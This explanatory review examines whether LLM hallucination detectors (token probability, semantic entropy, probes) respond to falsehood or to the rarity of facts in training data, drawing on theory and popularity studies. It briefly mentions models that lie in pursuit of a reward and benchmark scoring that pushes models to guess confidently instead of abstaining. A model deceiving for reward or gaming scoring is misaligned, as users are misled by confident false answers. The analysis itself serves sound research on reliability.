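# Do uncertainty-based error detectors track falsehood or training data rarity?

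## What the detectors measure, and how rarity alone can earn a good score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to catch them is to check each statement against an outside source, such as an encyclopedia. Uncertainty-based detectors instead measure the model's uncertainty about its answer, using the probabilities it assigns to the words, how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, or the activity inside the network. They flag answers with high uncertainty as probably wrong.

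Models also tend to be less sure, and more often wrong, about people, places and facts that appeared rarely in their training text. This makes it hard to tell whether a successful detector is responding to a sign of falsehood itself or to obscure topics, where false answers are more common. A detector that responds only to obscurity would flag correct answers about little-known subjects and miss errors about famous ones.

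### From next-token prediction to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The main stage of training adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text, without marking any sentence as true or false.

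*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why a model's token probabilities might carry information about truth. Lionel Messi is famous enough to have appeared many times in the training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the model will probably give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a" the distribution may be flat, and a token drawn from a flat distribution is likely to be wrong. The argument is that exposure in training sharpens the distribution, and that a sharp distribution goes with a true answer. Training frequency, which later critics raised as a problem, was therefore part of the original case for these detectors.

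The simplest detectors use the probability of the answer itself. If an answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and a low value counts as a sign of error. Every extra token shrinks the product, so many methods average over the tokens instead. Perplexity is a common form of the average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) )

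An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a probability of 0.216 and a perplexity of 1.67, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.6. A perplexity of 1 would mean complete certainty.

Entropy also takes in the tokens that the model did not choose. At a single position it is

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

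Token probability and entropy are both poor at picking out individual false details. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 18,785 short units of text in biographies written by ChatGPT and scored them with the token probabilities of other models. With Llama 3 8B, an open model, both scores had an AUROC of 0.57 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and both flagged far too much text. Some of the scores tested often gave high uncertainty to names and other informative words, whether or not they were right. The best method, Focus, reached 0.78. Among other changes, it multiplies each token's probability by a measure of how few documents contain the word and then rescales, which raises the probability of rare words relative to common ones. Focus also scores only keywords and passes uncertainty on from earlier tokens, so the improvement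 can't all be credited to the correction for rare words.

Some commercial systems return only text, without probabilities. Detectors for these systems repeat the question and check whether the answers agree. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a main passage and 20 further samples, and in one variant of their method a second model estimated, for each sentence r of the main passage, how likely each sample was to contradict it. The score is the average over the N samples:

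S(r) = (1/N) × Σ P(sample contradicts r)

Simple comparisons of wording go wrong here, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question, at a setting that lets the answers vary. They then put two answers in the same group if each one implied the other in the context of the question, leaving that judgement to another language model. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group c, and rescaling so that all the groups sum to one, gives P(c). The score is the entropy over groups:

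SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

If the probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c). If six of ten answers have one meaning, three have a second and the last has its own, the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, the method reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

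The grouping can fail. One model, asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Detectors can also query the model directly. Stated confidence is a number, usually a percentage, that the model writes when asked how sure it is. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true.

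Probes use the activations inside the network. A typical probe computes

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at some layer, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and a fitting procedure chooses w and b on examples with known labels. The labels vary between methods. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, list probes fitted to tell true sentences from false ones, and others fitted to predict semantic entropy, which contain no information about truth beyond what semantic entropy has. A probe fitted on right and wrong answers can exploit any regularity that separates them in its training examples. If the wrong answers mostly concern obscure subjects, a signal of obscurity will serve.

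What a score describes matters as much as the family it belongs to. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) separates the probability that a given statement is true from the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The second kind of score doesn't require an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained an extra output on a model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model could answer it. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* includes a cruder question-only score, the average log-probability of the question's own tokens. This measures how expected the question's wording is, which is close to a measure of familiarity. Semantic entropy is computed from answers, but it also gives one number per question, so it cannot rank a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question.

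No family of detectors performs best in every setting. On 1,000 trivia questions with Llama 3 8B, Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 for a probe trained on labelled data, 0.799 for semantic entropy, 0.759 for stated confidence and 0.727 for P(True). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks with three small open models. How the scores ranked on one task barely predicted how they ranked on another (a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13), and no score was consistently reliable.

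### What AUROC and calibration reward

AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one wrong answer and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher error score, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. The pairs usually come from the whole test set, so most of them match a wrong answer to one question with a right answer to a different question, perhaps on a far better-known subject.

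A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private benchmark of multiple-choice questions, includes a simple summary of calibration called the calibration gap, which is average stated confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had a negative gap on all four types of question in the benchmark.

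A score can rank well and still be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then estimate its chance of settling each one. The estimates were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve.

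### Falsehood, rarity and lack of knowledge

Falsehood, training frequency, popularity and lack of knowledge are easily confused in this literature. An answer is false if it doesn't match the world. Training frequency is the number of times an entity, phrase or fact occurs in the training text. Researchers often have no access to that text, so they use popularity, such as the number of views of a Wikipedia page, as a stand-in for training frequency. Lack of knowledge is a property of the model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) offers a working test for it. The model has accessible knowledge of a fact if some rewording of the question, change of instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding any hints.

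Rarity and error don't always go together. A model can get a fact wrong even if it appears often in the training text, and can retain one that appeared only a few times. Wikipedia readership is an imperfect guide to rarity, because a subject that draws many readers this year can be scarce in text collected two years earlier. Uncertainty also has sources other than rarity. Kang and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data or the question itself. A question with several good answers produces a wide spread of samples even if all of them are right.

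An answer can be true or false, and the subject of the question can be common or rare, which gives four cases. "Common" and "rare" here describe the subject, not how often the claim itself appears in print.

| Case | Example | Ideal detector of falsehood | Pure detector of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and true | Canberra as the capital of Australia | passes it | passes it |
| Common and false | Sydney as the capital of Australia | flags it | passes it |
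| Rare and true | The right birthplace for a forgotten botanist | passes it | flags it |
| Rare and false | A wrong birthplace for the same botanist | flags it | flags it |

The two detectors agree about common truths and rare falsehoods, so they score almost the same on a test set made up mostly of these. They differ only on rare truths and common falsehoods. Uncertainty may also give the least warning about common falsehoods, since *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that wrong answers become more confident and more consistent as the association between the entities in the question and answer grows stronger.

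### A thousand questions

A hypothetical example shows how well a detector can score using rarity alone. A model answers 1,000 questions, 500 about rare subjects and 500 about common ones. It gets 20% of the rare questions right and 80% of the common ones. The rare group therefore has 400 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and the common group has 100 wrong and 400 right. The detector flags every rare question and nothing else.

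There are 500 wrong and 500 right answers, hence 250,000 pairs. In 160,000 of them (400 × 400) the wrong answer is rare and the right one common, and the detector orders the pair correctly. In 10,000 (100 × 100) it is the other way round, and the detector gets the order backwards. The remaining 80,000 pairs lie within one group, where every answer has the same score, so they count as half:

AUROC = (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.80

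The AUROC is 0.50 within both the rare group and the common group, so the detector cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the subjects are equally frequent. It flags all 100 correct answers about rare subjects and misses all 100 wrong answers about common ones.

Checking calibration would not reveal that a detector tracks only rarity, either. Suppose the detector reports 20% confidence for each rare question and 80% for each common one, and these figures match the model's accuracy in each group. The detector is then perfectly calibrated, but it still cannot separate true answers from false ones within a group.

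The 0.80 depends on the questions as much as on the detector. If the model had answered 40% of the rare questions and 60% of the common ones correctly, the same detector would have scored 0.60, and with equal accuracy in the two groups it would have scored 0.50. The overall score also understates improvement within each group. If a better detector still ranked every rare question above every common one but ordered 70% of the pairs within each group correctly, its overall AUROC would rise only from 0.80 to 0.864. A detector unaffected by rarity would also score 0.80 if it ranked the wrong answer above the right one in 80% of pairs, whether the questions were rare, common or one of each.

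Semantic entropy's average of 0.790 is close to this figure. A score of this size cannot rule out that semantic entropy works by detecting rarity, unless someone also checks how frequency and accuracy vary across the test questions. The similarity is not evidence that it does work this way, because the accuracies in the example are invented.

A very similar effect has appeared in real data, with response length instead of rarity. Agnimo and colleagues used the number of tokens in the response as a baseline for their 46 scores. In one of their tasks, the model works from a document, and a response counts as hallucinated if any part of it conflicts with the document or lacks support there. This standard is different from factual falsehood. With Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses were hallucinated, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher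 than any of the uncertainty scores. Among responses of similar length, its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

Some of the real detectors did better on the same check, though not with every model. With Mistral 7B, answer probability and a related score stayed informative in all five length groups, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75. With the two Llama models, both scores dropped to around chance or below. This sort of control therefore has to be run separately for each model.

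### What the detectors were built to catch

Some designers ruled common falsehoods out of scope, so it would be unfair to fault their detectors for missing them. Farquhar and colleagues aim semantic entropy at what they call confabulations, answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They set aside models that are consistently wrong because their training data contained errors such as common misconceptions, models that lie in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality", and in their discussion they describe its target as hallucinations caused by a lack of knowledge.

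On that reading, some sensitivity to rarity is not a defect. Rare facts are among those a model is most likely to lack, so a method that looks for missing knowledge should react to them. But it should not react to a rare fact that the model has learned.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues scored it on whether it predicted incorrect answers of every kind, including consistent errors, for which they say it is not suited. They treat the result as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a probe that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This argument is suggestive rather than strong, because the probe was a simple classifier on the model's final hidden state, with 400 training examples per dataset, and may have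 done worse for lack of data. A high score against all errors also doesn't show how many of the detected errors were arbitrary, or how many concerned rare subjects.

Later work has often dropped the restriction. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, and most of the rest used the word for text that is unfaithful to a source document.

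Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Even that overstates the share, because it includes papers that acknowledged the difference but didn't account for it in their methods. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, before telling them what the study was about. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so.

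## Theory: why facts seen only once lead to errors

A model that has learned arithmetic can judge that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read that comparison. But knowing the birthdays of a million people doesn't reveal the next person's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary and prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to predict text well must get a predictable share of them wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". These proofs give a mathematical reason to expect rarity, uncertainty and error to occur together.

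Errors start with training models to predict text. Plenty of real text reports who ate what for lunch and where, so a good predictor must give sentences of that form a realistic share of its probability. But if the model generates one by filling in a person, a dish and a restaurant at random, the sentence is almost certainly false.

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. These answers are confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense because the model gave a different wrong date each time.

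### Estimating how much the training text leaves out

The proof begins with N training examples, each a question with its answer. Every question has one right answer, which nature picks at random from a list of possibilities, independently of all the other questions. (Some examples may have "I don't know" as the answer, which the theorem handles separately and the illustrations below ignore.)

The first quantity needed is the missing mass, the chance that the next question from the same source is one that the training examples never answered. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the share of examples that occur exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate:

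sr = (number of questions that appear exactly once) / N

Suppose ten training examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and the birthdays of two local councillors once each. The two councillors are singletons, and the singleton rate is 2/10 because the denominator counts examples, not people. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore a 20% chance that the next example is about someone new.

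This works because the ten examples come from the same source as any future one. If we remove one of the ten at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton, in which case none of the other nine mentions the same person. So 20% is also an estimate of the chance that the next example will mention someone new.

Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee for this estimate. If M is the missing mass and GT the share of samples that occur once, then with probability at least 1 − γ

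|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √( ln(4/γ) / N )

For 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, γ is 0.01 and ln(400) is 5.99. The right-hand side is 0.00001 + 2.42 × 0.00774, or about 0.019, so the singleton rate estimates the unseen share to within 1.9 percentage points. A million samples would narrow that to 0.6 points. The guarantee holds however common or rare the individual facts are, but it requires independent samples from an unchanging source. Web text doesn't meet either condition, because duplicated text isn't independent and news changes the source over time.

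A larger training set does not necessarily eliminate facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows, and that developers deliberately remove duplicates from training text.

### From unseen facts to wrong answers

The next step links unseen facts to errors through an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid answers from the training distribution, and the other half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can take the test without further training. It labels an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays K is 364. Kalai and colleagues prove that

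err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − k/K − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated answers that are wrong, err_IIV is the share of test items it mislabels, and k is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures calibration error as the gap between how often the model's answers exceed the 1/K threshold and how often answers in the training distribution do.

The model can fail the test by accepting a falsehood. It accepts a falsehood only if it gives it a probability above 1/K, so it also generates that falsehood more than 1/K of the time when asked the question. The same falsehood has a weight of at most 1/(2K) on the test, which explains the factor of 2. The model can also fail by rejecting a true answer to which it gives a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability answers about as often as such answers occur in the training distribution. Valid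 answers can make up at most k/K of that output, so the rest must be false.

On questions absent from training, the model can't beat chance at this test. Kalai and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that nature picks the right answer only after training has finished. Nothing in the model depends on the answer, so the expected rate of mislabelling is one half. If unseen questions make up a share M of the total, they contribute about M/2 to err_IIV. Doubling this gives M, and the singleton rate estimates M. Both the right answer and "I don't know" are valid, so k is 2, and the full theorem states that with at least 99% probability

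err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If birthdays have a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples, the model must get at least 18% of its answers wrong. This is the singleton rate minus 0.5 percentage points for the number of possible answers and 1.5 for the sample size. With 100,000 examples, the sample-size correction grows to 33 points and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors, although the Good-Turing estimate is already accurate at that size. A short list of possible answers also weakens the bound, since a question with four wrong answers subtracts 50 points.

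The earlier bound has different weaknesses. For 99% confidence Kalai and Vempala give it as

hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√N

The last term is only 2.2 points for 100,000 examples, but for birthdays the term before it is 300/364, or 82 points. This version suits lunches and citations, for which possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models have error rates barely above the lower bound. In the example with 100 million birthdays, one such model has an error rate of at most 20.1%.

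### Why a calibrated model should look unsure

Suppose a model put 90% of its probability on a single date for every person whose birthday it had never seen. That date would be right one time in 365, so the model's confidence would far exceed its accuracy. Training discourages this, because when a model gives too much total probability to its high-scoring answers, scaling down those probabilities lowers the training loss. δ should therefore end up small in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

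The calibrated model in the proof memorises every answer in its training data and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for people who are not in that data. Ten samples about an unseen person will all differ 88% of the time, which gives the maximum semantic entropy of 2.30. Ten samples about a person in the training data will all be right, so their semantic entropy is 0. If 20% of the test questions are about unseen people, semantic entropy has an AUROC above 0.999, and so does a program that ignores the model and checks whether the training data contain the question. Rarity, uncertainty and error coincide by construction, so a score on such a test cannot show which of them a detector tracks.

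The ideal model in this argument makes no errors about singletons, because it has memorised them. All its errors concern facts that never appeared in training, and the number of singletons is used only to estimate how many of those there are. The theorem therefore distinguishes only seen facts from unseen ones, and doesn't predict that accuracy rises steadily as a fact goes from one mention to ten to a hundred. Any such rise would need another cause, such as imperfect memorisation.

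Many real models satisfy the calibration assumption before post-training, which turns a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their wording. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer.

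### Errors that fall outside the theorem

Both proofs assume that the training text contains no false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, observe that the 2023 framework has no other notion of truth. A "fact" is whatever the source of the text contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. If nine in ten texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that matched them perfectly would answer "Sydney" nine times in ten, and its confidence would be calibrated to the text even though the answer is false. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy errors from their training text but don't analyze these errors formally.

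Other errors occur because a model cannot represent a pattern, however much data it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. The model's prediction is uncertain even though the phrase is common, so an uncertainty-based detector would work here for reasons unrelated to rarity.

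The theory does not easily explain invented citations. Kalai and Vempala expect most publications to appear several times in training text, on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers, so few should be singletons and models should have no statistical need to invent references. Yet models became notorious for doing so. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. If they are right about how often publications appear, many invented references are errors about material that was in the training text.

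Calibration can also fail. A large δ makes the lower bound useless, but it doesn't make the model accurate. The model that put 90% on one date would still get nearly every unseen birthday wrong, and ten samples from it would mostly agree. Das and Srivastava prove a more general version of this point. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and show that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Their proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. In this theory, errors come from saying new things without evidence, and only calibration ensures that the model is uncertain when it makes them.

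Post-training often worsens calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also found that post-training can break calibration, and that letting a base model reason before it answers can too. The base models that reasoned were systematically underconfident, so their uncertainty was higher than their error rate warranted.

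Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 0.9, the model loses nine points for an error, so answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, even though it cannot find the answers to some questions.

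Accuracy scoring could suppress variation between answers as well as "I don't know". Suppose a model gives one answer a 30% chance of being right and seven others 10% each. Sampling in those proportions earns 0.16 points on average (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²), while always giving the likeliest answer earns 0.30. A model optimised hard for accuracy would repeat that answer every time and be wrong in 70% of such cases, yet a detector that compares samples would measure perfect agreement. This follows from the scoring rule alone. How far actual post-training goes in this direction has to be measured, and DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays suggest that some variation can survive.

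### From an error rate to a single claim

The theorem gives an average error rate over many questions. It doesn't identify which answers are false, and for an arbitrary fact absent from the training data, the proof implies that nobody could identify them from the model alone, because the right answer is independent of everything in the model, including its token probabilities and internal activations. A detector that uses only the model can't rank the true birthday above the 364 false ones except by luck. At best, it can detect that the answer was absent from the training data.

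For facts like these, then, no detector can do better than one that detects missing knowledge. The theory is less informative about facts the model has seen, because its ideal model gets all of them right. A real model may give a false answer while its activations still contain information about the true one, and the proof does not rule out a detector that uses this information.

When a subject has some structure, a claim absent from the training data can still be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They add a "frontier" of candidates, such as plausible chemical formulas, that the training data make credible but do not settle. If the candidates a model proposes have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio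 of discoveries to falsehoods among them is γ/(1 − γ). That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5 and one per nine falsehoods at γ = 0.1. In their experiments, training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries, while earlier simulations by Miao and Kearns had linked singletons to more hallucinations. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar claim would therefore reject the discoveries along with the falsehoods.

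## Observed correlations between popularity, accuracy and confidence

Real models do far better on facts their training text mentions often than on facts it mentions only a few times, although the theorem doesn't predict this difference.

### Accuracy and training frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared open models' answers to trivia questions with the text the models were trained on. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, whose training data is public, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues excluded questions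 with no matching documents, so a jump in accuracy between unseen and seen facts cannot explain the rise.

Counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer is a crude measure, because only 33% of 300 manually checked matches contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still explains accuracy better than the subject's fame does. Over the whole test set, accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mention the subject alone, but this correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents. A famous subject therefore helps little when the fact itself is rare, so a rare subject and a rare fact are different explanations of an error.

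Questions about rare facts do not appear to be inherently harder. When Kandpal and colleagues let human annotators read the relevant Wikipedia text, the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Language models showed roughly the same trend when given the right paragraph.

They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, picked 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every matching document from the training text and retrained the model from scratch. The deletions removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had once had many matching documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model already did poorly on them. This is evidence that higher training frequency causes higher accuracy. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it does not show what a detector would have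 responded to.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, which takes less computation than counting entities in hundreds of gigabytes of text. Its dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions generated from a database of facts. They cover 16 types of relation (such as occupation, director or country) and subjects that range from famous to obscure. The correlation between answering correctly and the logarithm of the subject's page views was about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model.

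At GPT-3's overall accuracy of 35%, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for a detector that uses only page views, assuming that log page views are normally distributed with equal variance among right and wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues in effect used such a detector. Their system looks up a Wikipedia passage if the subject falls below a popularity threshold and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. It improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

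The link between popularity and accuracy depended on the relation. Accuracy clearly rose with popularity for questions about film directors, but for questions about countries it was high and did not rise with popularity. The names of people and places often reveal a country, so a model can guess correctly even when the subject is rare in its training data.

PopQA has since been used to test the detectors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the probability of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.83 on PopQA for instruction-tuned models and 0.88 for reasoning models. P(IK), which is computed from the question alone, reached 0.82 and 0.86. A detector can therefore perform nearly as well without using the answer. P(IK) could be tracking rarity or whether the model has learned the fact.

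### What changed with larger models

Both early studies suggested that accuracy on rare facts improves only slowly as models get larger. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo 20B answered 16% correctly and the far larger GPT-3 only 19%. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that, on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match humans or a strong system trained for the task.

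Newer models retain much more than this suggests. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, separating whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. They count a fact as stored if the model usually completes it correctly when given the article's text up to that point. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. (Asking which band first played at a certain club reverses the question of where the band first played.)

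GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without a reasoning step. In such models, popular and obscure facts differed by a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

The article's own text is a strong cue, so this test makes it easy for a model to show that it has stored a fact. All the facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training text, and even a little-read article is far from the rarest material a model encounters. Among facts like these, though, leading models have mostly stored the rarer ones but find them hard to recall. A detector could therefore respond to difficulty of recall even when the model has stored the right answer. The memorising model in the theory does not allow for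 this possibility.

### Popularity of the subject, the answer and the pair

These studies relate accuracy to the popularity of the subject or the frequency of the right answer. But a detector has to judge the answer the model gave, so Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, also measured the popularity of the models' own answers. They asked models for the directors of films (10,964 questions), the performers of songs (2,157) and the birthplaces of basketball players (13,309). They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the answer, and confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens.

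The first version of the study, from May 2025, covered Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and ChatGPT. In 7 of the 9 combinations of model and dataset, the subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. This suggests that familiarity can raise confidence without adding knowledge.

The revised version, which adds three Qwen2.5 models, supports this less well. It reports partial correlations, which measure how two quantities move together after removing what the other popularity measures explain. The correlation with confidence is larger than the one with accuracy in 5 of the same 9 combinations, including all three on basketball, and in none of the 6 new ones. The two correlations also hold different things constant, the right answer's popularity for accuracy and the popularity of the model's own answer for confidence.

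Comparing the two correlations is also statistically problematic, because an ordinary rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome cannot exceed √(3a(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. ChatGPT got 94% of the film questions right, so the correlation between popularity and accuracy could not exceed about 0.4 even if popularity separated right from wrong answers perfectly. Confidence takes many values, so its correlation with popularity has no such limit and can be larger for purely arithmetical reasons.

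Looking only at wrong answers is a better test, because all of them are false and any pattern in their confidence must come from something other than truth. Among wrong answers, confidence rose with the subject's popularity in 14 of 15 combinations, but the partial correlations were small, at most 0.17. Confidence correlated more strongly with how often the subject and the wrong answer appeared together for films (0.18 to 0.50) and songs (0.14 to 0.66), but almost not at all for basketball, where players and cities seldom share a document. Models were more confident in a false director or performer who often appears alongside the film or song, so a detector based on token probability will tend to miss those errors.

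Wrong answers tended to be better known than the right ones but to co-occur with the subject less often. For the five open models, 44% to 79% of wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, depending on the dataset, while only 5% to 47% co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did.

ChatGPT's errors about films are an exception. The median wrong director had pages in 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the right one. For basketball players' birthplaces, the median was 186 for the wrong city and 75 for the right one, and ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same few cities. A big city is a sensible guess when a model has no information about where a player was born, so a preference for popular answers doesn't necessarily mean that popularity overrode information the model had.

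Ni and colleagues then tried to predict whether each answer was right. The table gives the share of answers each method classified correctly, averaged over the six models, after they rebalanced the most lopsided test sets.

| Information used | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 70.3% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Popularity of the model's answer | 67.7% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
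| Co-occurrence of subject and answer | 87.6% | 87.3% | 62.0% |
| Token probability | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% |
| Token probability and all three counts | 91.4% | 88.0% | 71.8% |

The first row is close to the pure rarity detector described earlier, and token probability outperforms it by 11 to 14 percentage points on every dataset. Adding the subject's popularity to token probability raises the average only from 77.1% to 77.9%. On these questions, token probability reflects more than the subject's popularity.

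For films and songs, co-occurrence predicts errors better than token probability does, but using it partly amounts to checking the answer against Wikipedia. A film and its director usually appear together in several Wikipedia documents. In the open models' answers, the median number of documents shared with the film was at most one for wrong directors and between 11 and 24 for correct ones.

In the first version of Ni and colleagues' paper, adding popularity information to confidence improved the prediction of correctness by 5.24% on average. In the revised version, it raised the share of correct predictions from 77.1% to 83.7%. Some of this gain could come from fitting a flexible classifier, so they also trained the same small network on confidence alone. Its AUROC was 0.840, and adding co-occurrence raised it to 0.877. Co-occurrence therefore carries information that token probability lacks,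 though much of that information may be about whether the answer is true.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

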